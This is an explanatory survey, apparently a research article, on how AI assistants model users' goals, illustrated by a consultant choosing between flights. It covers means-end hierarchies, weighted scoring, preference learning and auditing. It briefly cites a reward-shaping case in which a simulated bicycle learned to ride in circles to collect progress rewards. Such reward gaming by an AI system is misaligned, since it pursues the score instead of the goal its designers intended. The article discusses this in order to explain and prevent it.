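Some people behaved differently because Tempo was recording them. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp completely. A hierarchy built from such a week may reflect how they would like to behave rather than how they usually do. A few participants became less aware of the recording over time, and one forgot that Tempo was running, but by then they were also less likely to pause it for something private.

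Tempo records only what happens on the computer, and it overrepresented work among participants' strivings. Participants described relationships and health as central to their goals, but little of either appeared in the screenshots. The consultant's evenings at home would leave almost no trace, so Tempo might infer that the consultant wants the direct flight only because of the next morning's meeting.

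### Comparing the three routes

The systems have different purposes and no study has tested them on the same people, so a comparison has to be rough:

| Source of the hierarchy | Burden on the user | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | About 17 minutes for three functions with Ladderbot | Reasons the user can put into words, on the chosen subject | Accepting an intermediate reason as the end |
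| Conversation | Little beyond the task itself | Goals that bear on the current task | Never proposing the right goal |
| Behaviour | Constant recording, 12 questions and time to review the results | Many parts of life, but only as they appear on a screen | Giving an activity a purpose it did not have |

Because the sources have different errors, an assistant could use one to check another. The consultant's bookings might show a strong preference for direct flights home but not for direct flights out. The assistant couldn't infer the reason from this pattern, but it would know what to ask about. After the next routine booking, it could ask what would go wrong if the flight home landed two hours later. The consultant could answer in a few seconds, and the answer could include the link to bedtime, which no screenshot contains.

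The graph should also record where each link came from. A link that the consultant stated unprompted is better supported than one the model suggested and the consultant agreed with, and both are better supported than a guess that nobody has reviewed. Tempo already marks the entries that users have edited or confirmed. An assistant could extend this to every link, and ask before spending the consultant's money based on a guess.

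## How would an assistant choose by the hierarchy?

Even if the consultant has confirmed every link in the graph, the assistant can't yet choose tonight's flight. The links don't show how much of one end the consultant would give up for the other, or how likely each flight is to achieve either.

### Scoring the two flights

To choose, the assistant needs a weight for each end, the chance that each flight achieves it, and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule multiplies each chance by the end's weight and adds up the results for each flight.

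Suppose family life has a weight of 0.7 and reliability a weight of 0.3. The direct flight cannot make bedtime, but it has a 95% chance of getting the consultant to the morning meeting fully prepared. The one-stop flight has a 90% chance of making bedtime and an 80% chance of getting the consultant to the meeting fully prepared. The second figure is lower because the suitcase of samples might miss the connection even if the consultant makes it.

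| Flight | Home before bedtime (weight 0.7) | Ready for the meeting (weight 0.3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| One stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |

The one-stop flight scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87 and wins easily.

The assistant can estimate the chances from timetables and delay records. When several things have to go right, it multiplies their chances. If there is a 92% chance of making the connection and then a 98% chance of getting through the traffic in time, the chance of making bedtime is about 90%. The more links a ladder has, the lower the chance that all of them hold. The wine-cooler drinker's ladder had five links between the taste of the drink and good family life. If each held nine times out of ten, all five would hold 59% of the time.

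The consultant has to supply the weights, but rough ones are enough. The two flights tie when the weight on family life is 1/7, and the one-stop flight is the better choice at any higher weight. The assistant therefore needs to ask about the weights only if tomorrow's meeting might matter at least six times as much to the consultant as tonight's bedtime.

The assistant could ask the consultant, "If you were going to miss both, which would you rather I fixed, and how much more would that help?" This is a better question than "How important is family life to you?" because tonight's choice affects one bedtime and one meeting, not all of family life or a whole career. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney has warned that people often judge importance without considering how much is at stake in the decision. The consultant's answer could change from week to week even though their ends stay the same.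 For example, the meeting deserves more weight if the client will decide tomorrow whether to renew the contract.

The assistant can also check the weights by working out what else they imply. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 imply that the consultant should choose a flight with a 41% chance of making bedtime and no chance of making the meeting over tonight's direct flight. If the consultant finds that absurd, the weight on family life is too high.

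Adding the results assumes that it doesn't matter which successes and failures occur together. Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), explain how to test this with a pair of gambles. In this case, one coin toss could decide whether the consultant makes both bedtime and the meeting or misses both, and another could decide which one of the two the consultant makes. Both tosses score 0.5, but someone who dreads everything going wrong at once would prefer the second. For such a person, the assistant should subtract a penalty for missing both. The penalty would have to be almost 12 times the value of a perfect evening to change tonight's choice, because the chance of missing both is 5% on the direct flight and at most 10% on the other.

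### Which wants get a weight?

Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) separates fundamental objectives, the essential reasons for caring about a decision, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. Only fundamental objectives should get weights. "Direct flight" and "no missed connections" are means objectives, and they affect the score by changing the chances of making bedtime and the meeting.

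Keeney defines a fundamental objective relative to a particular decision, so it need not be something wanted for its own sake. For tonight's booking, "home before bedtime" can be a fundamental objective even though the consultant wants it for the sake of family life, because it is the only part of family life that differs between the two flights. This helps the assistant, which can estimate the chance of landing by eight o'clock but would struggle to estimate a flight's effect on family life as a whole.

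The shortcut fails when an option serves family life in another way. Suppose the consultant could stay overnight, take a morning flight and collect the child from school. An assistant that scored only bedtime would give the afternoon together no credit. It would have to go one level higher and compare what an evening and an afternoon each add to family life. If the consultant were deciding whether to take a job with less travel, the assistant would also have to consider weekends, holidays and income.

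Keeney also distinguishes the means to an objective from its parts. Bedtimes and weekends are parts of family life, so the assistant divides the weight of family life between them. A direct flight gets no share because it is a means to being there at bedtime. An assistant that confused the two might move weight from bedtimes to flights.

### Counting the same reason twice

Suppose the assistant also notices from the booking log that the consultant likes direct flights, and it adds a bonus of 0.6 for any direct flight. Tonight's direct flight now scores 0.885, just above the one-stop flight's 0.87, so the assistant books the direct flight even though it arrives too late for bedtime.

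The consultant wanted direct flights for the sake of bedtime and the meeting, which the score already includes. The bonus counts both again, and it counts bedtime even when the direct flight lands too late for it. On an ordinary evening nobody would notice this, because a direct flight that landed in time and scored 0.95 would win with or without the bonus.

The same mistake can arise when an assistant keeps a flat list of goals. The goal-counting reward that Ma and colleagues use gives every goal the same weight. With "home before bedtime" and "ready for the meeting" on the list, the one-stop flight would satisfy 1.7 goals on average and the direct flight 0.95. If the list also contained "direct flight", the direct flight's total would rise to 1.95, and it would be chosen instead. This count is their formal definition, but in their working system a language model is given the likely goals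 and picks an action, so it might detect that one goal is only a means to another.

Developers of learning systems ran into a related problem with reward shaping, the practice of giving software extra rewards for making progress. In one case, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its destination but not penalized for moving away. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, works out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

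Their solution starts by giving every situation *s* a number, Φ(*s*), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* is then:

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The extra rewards along any route cancel because the system gains each situation's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. The remainder depends on where the route starts, which the system's choices can't change.

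In the flight example, let γ be 1. "Holding a direct ticket" has a potential of 0.6, and the situations before booking and after the trip have a potential of 0. The assistant gains 0.6 when it books the direct flight and loses 0.6 when the trip ends. The direct flight's total returns to 0.285, so the one-stop flight wins again. The original bonus broke the rule because it was never subtracted later.

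Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward without this form, there is some environment and original reward where adding it makes the wrong policy look best. This doesn't happen in every case, and tonight any bonus below 0.585 would leave the one-stop flight ranked first. But an assistant that meets new timetables every week can't count on its bonuses staying small enough.

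The consultant's habit of booking direct flights can still help an assistant decide where to look. The assistant could check those flights first because they usually suit the consultant, then score every flight it finds only on bedtime and the meeting.

### Wants with no further reason

A bonus for "direct" is correct if the consultant dislikes changing planes in itself, because avoiding a change is then an end and needs its own weight. To find out, the assistant can ask whether the consultant would still prefer the direct flight if both flights landed at the same time and carried the same risk.

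If so, the assistant also has to find out how much the consultant would give up to avoid changing planes. Suppose the consultant would accept a 5-percentage-point lower chance of making bedtime. Avoiding the change is then worth 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, which raises the direct flight's value from 0.285 to 0.32. The dislike is far too weak to decide tonight's booking, but it would decide between two flights that were otherwise almost equal.

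The bedtime stories from earlier help the child learn to read and are also the best part of the consultant's day, so they get a weight for the pleasure plus credit for whatever they contribute to the child's reading. This isn't double counting as long as the weight covers only what the consultant would still value if the stories taught the child nothing.

The assistant should treat "I don't know why" differently from "I just like it". A consultant who can't explain a preference may have a reason they haven't yet put into words, so the assistant should mark that ladder as unfinished. In the meantime, it can follow the preference when doing so means giving up little and ask again when it would mean giving up a lot.

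### Loops

The consultant's sleep and work each serve the other. An assistant that kept adding each one's value to the other's could increase both forever, but it can calculate a total once it orders them by time.

Suppose a good night's sleep is worth 0.2 for its own sake and a good day's work 0.3. A good night makes a good workday 50 percentage points more likely, and a good workday makes a good night 40 points more likely. The value of sleeping well tonight is then:

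- 0.2 for the sleep itself
- 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for tomorrow's work
- 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 for tomorrow night's sleep
- 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 for work the day after

The first night and day together add 0.35, the second pair adds 0.07, and each later pair adds a fifth as much as the pair before it. The total approaches 0.4375. Dividing 0.35 by 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) gives this total directly.

If the consultant valued neither sleep nor work for its own sake, every line would be zero. A loop can pass value between wants only if at least one of them has its own weight or a link to an end outside the loop. The total stays finite only if the effects fade. If a good night guaranteed a good workday and a good workday guaranteed a good night, each pair of a night and a workday would add the same amount forever. The assistant would then have to stop counting at some date, such as the end of the month,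 or use a discount factor so that distant days count for less.

Some loops have no order in time, such as the one between saving the environment and avoiding landfills in the recycling study. For a given person, the two goals may be different names for the same want. If so, the assistant should merge them before scoring, or it will count that want twice.

### Ends that people refuse to trade

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one value make up for a loss in any other. If the consultant says "I will never miss my daughter's birthday", a weight of 0.7, or even 0.99, misrepresents the promise, because a large enough benefit at work could still outweigh it.

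The assistant could instead give the birthday strict priority and consider work only to break ties. But this leads to strange choices when flights might be late. The assistant would choose a flight with a 95.1% chance of arriving in time over one with a 95% chance, even if the first was much worse for the next day's meeting.

A minimum chance is more practical. The assistant could rule out any flight with less than, say, a 95% chance of arriving in time for the birthday, then score the rest as usual. If the birthday were tonight, this rule would reject both flights, and the assistant would have to look for another means, such as leaving the meeting early, or tell the consultant that nothing available is good enough. In explaining the constitution for its model Claude, a document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Anthropic says that fixed rules can make a model's actions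 more predictable and easier to test, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore keeps absolute rules for a few very high-stakes matters.

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues also treat wants as requirements, but they deal with wants that the user never mentioned. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist wants to see the river and the city centre on the way, but doesn't say so because every route they can imagine passes through both. The agent knows about the metro and could send the tourist underground, where they would see neither.

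Tulli and colleagues' method looks for states that the user would pass through on every route to the goal, given what the user might believe about the world. It treats these states as possible hidden wants and looks for a plan that includes as many of them as possible. If the agent can't reach one of them, it asks whether the user needs it. They prove that asking about the unreachable states first is an optimal strategy for minimizing the number of questions.

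A consultant who says "get me a direct flight home" may leave out bedtime for the same reason, if every direct flight they have taken landed in time. Tonight's flight doesn't, so the assistant should ask about bedtime first. However, the method assumes that users always answer correctly, and it cannot represent a want that matters only a little. After the consultant says that bedtime matters, the assistant still needs to know whether it is a requirement or something to weigh against the meeting.

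People don't always mean "never" literally. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who called a value absolute often made exceptions once they considered cases where the harm was small or unlikely. Before turning a "never" into a rule, the assistant could ask whether the consultant would accept a 1% risk of missing the birthday.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

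Both companies tell their models to consider the purpose of a request as well as its wording. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals, the deeper motives behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The constitution also lists unstated standards that a response should meet. It warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

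OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version in October 2026, gives as the reason that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new text, models should consider how a user might respond to facts or consequences the user has overlooked, such as the possibility of later regretting an angry email. The model can raise this, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

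Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The late flight case is harder than the angry email case because the consultant has good reasons for either booking.

The rules on memory are more specific. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that models should separate what a user said from what the model inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When an action has serious consequences or the situation is unclear, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

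These documents are written guidance, and neither contains a particular user's wants, the links between them or any weights. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write and rank example responses for training later models. A model trained this way may well infer why the consultant wants a direct flight, but it doesn't have to record the answer or calculate a score. Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

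The guidance does affect how an assistant should use a score if it has one. Suppose the consultant has given the standing instruction "always book me direct flights home". Adding a bonus for direct flights to the score would be a mistake, because it would count the consultant's reasons twice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions have levels of authority, which settle whose instruction applies when two conflict. These levels are not weights to add to the user's other wants.

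So although the one-stop flight scores 0.87 and the direct flight 0.285, the assistant should not buy the one-stop ticket without asking. It should tell the consultant that tonight's direct flight lands after bedtime, and that the one-stop flight would probably arrive in time but its connection puts tomorrow's meeting at greater risk. If seats are about to run out and the consultant hasn't replied, the assistant could follow the instruction by buying a refundable direct ticket, which would still leave time to change the booking.

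## How do learned preference models represent the same user?

An assistant that never asks for reasons can still learn from the consultant's bookings. Each booking is a comparison, because the consultant saw at least two flights and chose one. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

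The model gives each option a score, *r*. The probability that a person prefers option A to option B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

Suppose the model's only feature is whether a flight is direct, and that feature has a weight of 2. A direct flight scores 2 and a one-stop flight scores 0, so the model predicts a 0.88 probability that the consultant will choose the direct flight.

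Developers choose the weight that makes the recorded choices most probable. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen))) over all the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the chosen option scored 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored 2 lower. If the consultant had taken the direct flight on 22 trips out of 25, the best weight would be almost exactly 2. But the consultant has taken it every time, so a larger weight always fits better. Developers usually stop the growth with a penalty on large weights, and we will suppose that it stops at 2.

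Developers fit a reward model for a language model in the same way, but a neural network computes the score from the text of a prompt and a response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to score the preferred one higher. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write responses that score well.

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as scores of 50 and 0. The consultant's model can therefore rank tonight's flights, but its scores don't show whether either flight is good enough.

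The model still gives the direct flight 0.88 tonight because the flight is still direct. The error comes from the model's lack of data on arrival times, not from learning from choices. A model trained with arrival times, on past choices in which the direct flight sometimes landed late, could learn that landing before bedtime matters more to the consultant than flying direct. It could then get tonight's booking right without a graph, an interview or any information about the consultant having a child.

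### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and showed that it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

In the older method, the assistant earns points for high-scoring responses and loses points for drifting away from its original version. A number called β sets how much the drift costs. For any reward model, a formula gives the assistant that strikes the best balance. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows how to turn this formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the assistant:

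*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained assistant gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ is the same probability for the original assistant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers adjust the assistant until the formula's predictions match people's choices.

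If the original assistant recommends each of two flights half the time, β is 1, and the direct flight scores 2 points higher, the trained assistant recommends the direct flight about 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. The consultant's preference is now part of the same parameters that the assistant uses for everything else it writes.

### One model for many people

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores to them. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that the result suits an "average user" who may not exist.

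Pooling people's comparisons doesn't even recover their average scores. Suppose 60% of travellers prefer a direct flight by 2 points and 40% prefer a cheaper one-stop flight by 6. The one-stop flight's average score is 1.2 points higher. But the first group picks the direct flight 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so the direct flight wins about 53% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted model therefore ranks it first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average score when people's preferences differ.

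Personalised models keep a large shared part and add a small part for each user. Researchers have built the small part in several ways:

- **A latent user variable.** Poddar and colleagues' method, VPL, feeds a few of a user's choices into a network that summarises them as a list of numbers. The reward model takes this list as an extra input, so the same response can score differently for different users. The network gives a range of likely values for each number, which lets the system pick the questions that would narrow the range most. In simulated robot tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.
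- **Weights over shared rewards.** LoRe learns a small set of reward functions from everybody's choices. Each user's score is a weighted average of them, so for a new user the system has to fit only the weights.
- **User types.** PAL places a few typical users in a space of possible responses, treats each real user as a blend of them, and scores a response by its distance from that blend. EM-DPO, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, learns what types of user there are and a way of responding to each. A companion method then looks for one strategy that leaves no group too badly off.

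Poddar and colleagues simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and removed the comparisons on which these users agreed, so a shared model could do little better than guess. VPL raised accuracy from the shared model's 50% or so to about 75%. Bose and colleagues reported a gain from 62.5% to 71.0% on PRISM, a collection of real conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' responses.

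Later work has not reproduced the gain on PRISM. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, ran the earlier methods beside a new one, VRF, which also combines shared rewards but gives less influence to uncertain estimates. The table shows how often each model picked the response that the user preferred:

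| Test data | Shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 90.4% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Real ratings of summaries | 60.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Real conversations (PRISM) | 60.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

VRF did best throughout, but on real people it beat the shared model by only about two points. The larger gain came from simulated users whose tastes are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is almost exactly the structure that VRF assumes. On PRISM, the average gap between VRF's predicted probabilities and how often it was right was also 68% smaller than the shared model's. More accurate probabilities could help an assistant decide when to ask the user.

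Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the data-preparation code behind LoRe's published results. The code stored each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, and each chosen response as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they fixed the error in their replication, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that a preprocessing bug had affected the published figures.

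Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, another collection of real people's choices, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and it made no difference even for users with more than 200 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

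The method can find strong personal preferences. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This suggests that these datasets contain little personal signal that the method can detect, though people may still want different things. Ratings of chatbot answers on many subjects may also be a poor guide to the consultant's travel choices, which are nearly the same every week. None of these studies included a means-end hierarchy, so they don't show that one would predict better.

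### The same choices for different reasons

More bookings would not necessarily reveal the consultant's reasons. Suppose a learner has two features, "direct" and "home before bedtime". On ordinary evenings the direct flight has both and the one-stop flight has neither, so the learner can divide the 2 points between them in any way and fit the log equally well:

| Weight on "direct" | Weight on "home before bedtime" | Chance of choosing direct, ordinary evening | Chance of choosing direct, tonight |
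|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of the same kind of data would show which explanation is right. Developers therefore need another way to choose between them. A common method penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which would select the middle row because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The assistant would then treat both options for tonight's booking as equally likely because its developers chose that penalty, not because of anything the consultant did.

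Choices of a different kind could separate the explanations:

| Two explanations for the same bookings | A choice that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Wants to be home before bedtime, or dislikes changing planes | A late direct flight or an earlier one-stop flight |
| Dislikes changing planes, or worries about missing a connection | A direct flight or a cheaper one-stop flight with a three-hour connection, both landing at the same time |
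| Cares about the child's bedtime, or about their own | Tonight's two flights, in a week when the child is away |
| Wants to be there at bedtime itself, or wants time with the child | An evening flight, or a morning flight that leaves the afternoon free |
| Prefers direct flights, or takes whatever the website lists first | The usual flights in a different order |

So choices can sometimes reveal ends as well as surface preferences, but most of these situations will be rare in the log of someone who makes the same trip every week. The assistant could pose them as hypotheticals and ask the consultant what they would do, although people may not book the way they say they would. Or it could ask why the direct flight matters, which might settle several rows at once, subject to the doubts about self-reports discussed earlier.

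*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that even many choices between pairs are not, in general, enough to closely approximate a person's preferences. They can be enough if the options and the preferences meet certain conditions, but the numerical scores behind the preferences are harder to recover than the ranking. Learning from choices therefore depends on assumptions about people's preferences, and a means-end hierarchy is one source of them. If the consultant says that flying direct is only a means, the learner can fix its weight at zero, which leaves only the last row of the weights table.

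A related problem arises when people disagree. Suppose a group of travellers choose a window seat half the time and an aisle seat half the time. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous choices like these could come from very different situations. Every traveller might be choosing almost at random, half might always want the window and half the aisle, or nobody might care but the form made them pick one. A developer should treat the disagreement as noise in the first situation, personalise in the second and allow for indifference in the third.

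Asking the same people twice identifies the travellers with firm but opposite tastes, because they repeat their answers while the others often change theirs. Letting people answer "no preference" identifies those who don't care. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers need both kinds of data to tell all the situations apart. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work on users who belong to hidden groups. That work argues that choices between two responses may not be enough to distinguish the groups, and calls for richer feedback.

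The same reasoning applies to one person on different occasions. If the consultant takes the window seat on half their flights, they might not care, or they might want the window in the morning and the aisle at night. Repeating the question for the same flight, with "no preference" as an option, would help distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't explain why they want the aisle at night.

### Profiles and rubrics

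Several systems learn from a user's behaviour but write part of what they learn as text. A profile describes the user, and a rubric lists the criteria a good response should meet. A language model or a reward model then uses this text to score the options.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a rubric of what that user wanted covered. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human raters scored how well the answers met the rubric, giving the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model picked the answer that followed the rubric at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area.

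That figure is a weaker test of personalisation than it seems, because the models had no information about the user. They could beat chance because some criteria would suit almost anyone. The answers that avoided the rubric were also somewhat worse in general. On questions about society and culture, for instance, raters gave them 4.30 for helpfulness and the others 4.97.

When the researchers put the user's past questions straight into the prompt, the reward models became less accurate. When they trained a separate model to turn this history into a rubric and gave the reward models the rubric instead, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without any history. With the true rubric, accuracy was nearly perfect. This suggests that finding a user's criteria is harder than applying them, although the true rubric had an unusual advantage because the answers were written to follow or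 avoid it.

The benchmark also included SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona for each user to guide the reward model. It scored between 58% and 62%, at most about 1.5 points above an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But with only one question per user, it had little to build a persona from.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked at preferences that change with the situation. One simulated user is a researcher who wants papers to focus on classical methods when writing with one colleague and to embrace computational methods when writing with another. Ten language models read eight past conversations and wrote down the preference that applied to a new request. No model exceeded 50% precision (the share of what it wrote that was correct) or 65% recall (the share of the true preference that it found). The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better. An assistant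 could make the same kind of mistake by treating the consultant's outbound and return flights alike.

The written hypotheses in Yoon and colleagues' method are also profiles. A profile or rubric can include a means without the end it serves, as "favours low cost" does. A rubric that lists both "direct flight" and "lands before bedtime" could also count the same reason twice.

### Why "explicit" and "latent" are ends of a range

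Developers can also make a model more readable without putting preferences into words during training. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models with several scorers, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. Ordinary training produced experts that behaved much alike. The researchers added penalties that pushed the router to rely on few experts at a time and the experts to differ.

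The model was trained on questions from online forums without topic labels, yet its experts came to specialise in academic, professional, cooking or fiction questions. About 85% of the questions that most strongly activated an expert belonged to its main topic, compared with 61% under ordinary training. The separate experts also made personalisation easier. With 50 examples of a new preference, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary version. However, accuracy on the forum data was two to three points lower, and a label like "cooking" only identifies where an expert applies, without explaining what the user wants or why.

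The systems differ in how much they put into words and how much they leave in fitted numbers:

| Form | In words | In fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, shared or with a latent user variable | Nothing | What the user wants and how much it matters |
| Separate experts | Topic labels, which researchers add after training | The experts' scores and the router |
| Written profile | A description of the user | How the description affects each score |
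| Rubric with learned scoring | The criteria | How well an option meets them and how much each one counts |
| Flight model with two named features | "Direct" and "home before bedtime" | One weight for each |
| Means-end hierarchy | Wants and the links between them | Any weights and chances that the assistant estimates from data |

The flight model is both learned and readable, because its only parameters are the weights of two named features. A written profile is also readable, but the scoring model that interprets it may have billions of parameters. A hierarchy may not be entirely explicit in use either, since an assistant might rely on a language model to judge whether a new option, such as a free afternoon, serves family life.

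An assistant could therefore combine the two approaches. The consultant would state the ends, and the assistant would estimate from past choices how much each one matters. If the consultant forgot to mention a dislike of changing planes, the assistant would wrongly attribute the effect of that dislike to bedtime or the meeting. It could detect the mistake by looking at choices between flights that differ only in whether they involve a change of planes.

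## Which can a user or an auditor inspect?

If the consultant opens the assistant's settings before tonight's booking, they can read the flight graph in a few seconds. But the link from "direct flight" to "home before bedtime" might come from something the consultant said or from a language model's guess, and the assistant might choose the flight without using the graph.

Inspecting a preference model means checking whether a person can read it, whether they can trace an entry to the evidence for it, and whether what they read drives the assistant's behaviour. A user inspects only the model of their own preferences. An auditor, such as a regulator or a company's safety team, checks the assistant on behalf of many users. The auditor can run experiments on the assistant, but is less likely than the user to know why that user wants, for example, to be home by eight.

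### Reading an entry and tracing it

The computer scientist Judy Kay argued in the 1990s for "scrutable" user models, which people can examine and correct. Kay's um toolkit stored each belief about a user alongside the evidence for it. In 2019, Krisztian Balog, Filip Radlinski and Shushan Arakelyan replaced the usual long list of ratings in a recommender system with short statements about what the user likes. When tested on past ratings, their system did about as well as standard methods.

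Meta now runs a similar system on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model proposes interests, such as painting, from a person's recent activity. The person can see some of these interests, remove them and add others. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% accurate.

That figure covers only what was on the screen, and a reader can spot a wrong entry much more easily than a missing one. In a separate test, the first ten interests that Meta's model proposed included 29% of those that users had confirmed or supplied themselves. The share was low partly because users had far more than ten interests.

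Meta's system also links each inferred interest to the events in the user's history that support it, and drops interests with too little support. When the minimum was raised from no events to three, the share of retained interests that matched a reference profile rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the reference profile that the system retained fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. The same rule would work badly for a graph of reasons, because the consultant may mention bedtime only once.

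Real evidence can also lead to a false conclusion. In 41% of the cases where Meta's users rejected an interest, they had viewed the content without being interested in it. In another 29%, the interest had been temporary. The consultant's log could likewise correctly record 25 direct flights under the false heading "dislikes changing planes".

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests a related problem, in which a model makes claims about a user that go beyond what it knows. It gives a model a few facts about someone and asks it, for example, to describe their home or guess what stresses them most. A second model extracts every claim about the user and compares it with both the facts supplied and the user's true attributes, because a lucky guess can be true without any evidence behind it. Users may not catch such guesses themselves. *GISTBench* (2026), which checks inferred interests against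 people's histories, cites earlier research in which users found model-written explanations plausible but often could not tell when the model had made them up.

Deployed products mostly let people read entries without showing the reasons behind them. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page lists topics, and ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't link preferences to the ends they serve. People also can't tell from an entry whether the system will use it.

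### Change one node

An auditor can test whether a graph drives an assistant's choices by changing one node and seeing whether the choices change as the graph implies:

1. Pick a decision and work out from the graph which option should win.
2. Change one node and work out the winner again.
3. Run the assistant many times with each version, since a language model's answers vary, and compare its choices with the predictions.
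4. Repeat with a node that should make no difference.

With the weights and chances from the scoring example, the predictions for tonight are:

| Change to the graph | Direct flight's score | One-stop flight's score | Flight that should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.87 | One stop |
| Remove "home before bedtime" | 0.285 | 0.24 | Direct |
| Remove "ready for the meeting" | 0 | 0.63 | One stop |
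| Remove "child learns to read" | 0.285 | 0.87 | One stop |

If the assistant still recommends the one-stop flight without the bedtime node, it may be ignoring the graph, or it may have read about the child in an old conversation. The auditor can tell which by repeating the test on a copy of the assistant that has the graph but no other memory.

The test also depends on which evening the auditor chooses. On an ordinary evening, the direct flight is better for both bedtime and the meeting, so removing either node alone should not change the booking. An assistant that ignored the graph and always booked direct would therefore pass. The auditor would have to remove both nodes to detect this, because the graph would then give no reason to prefer either flight.

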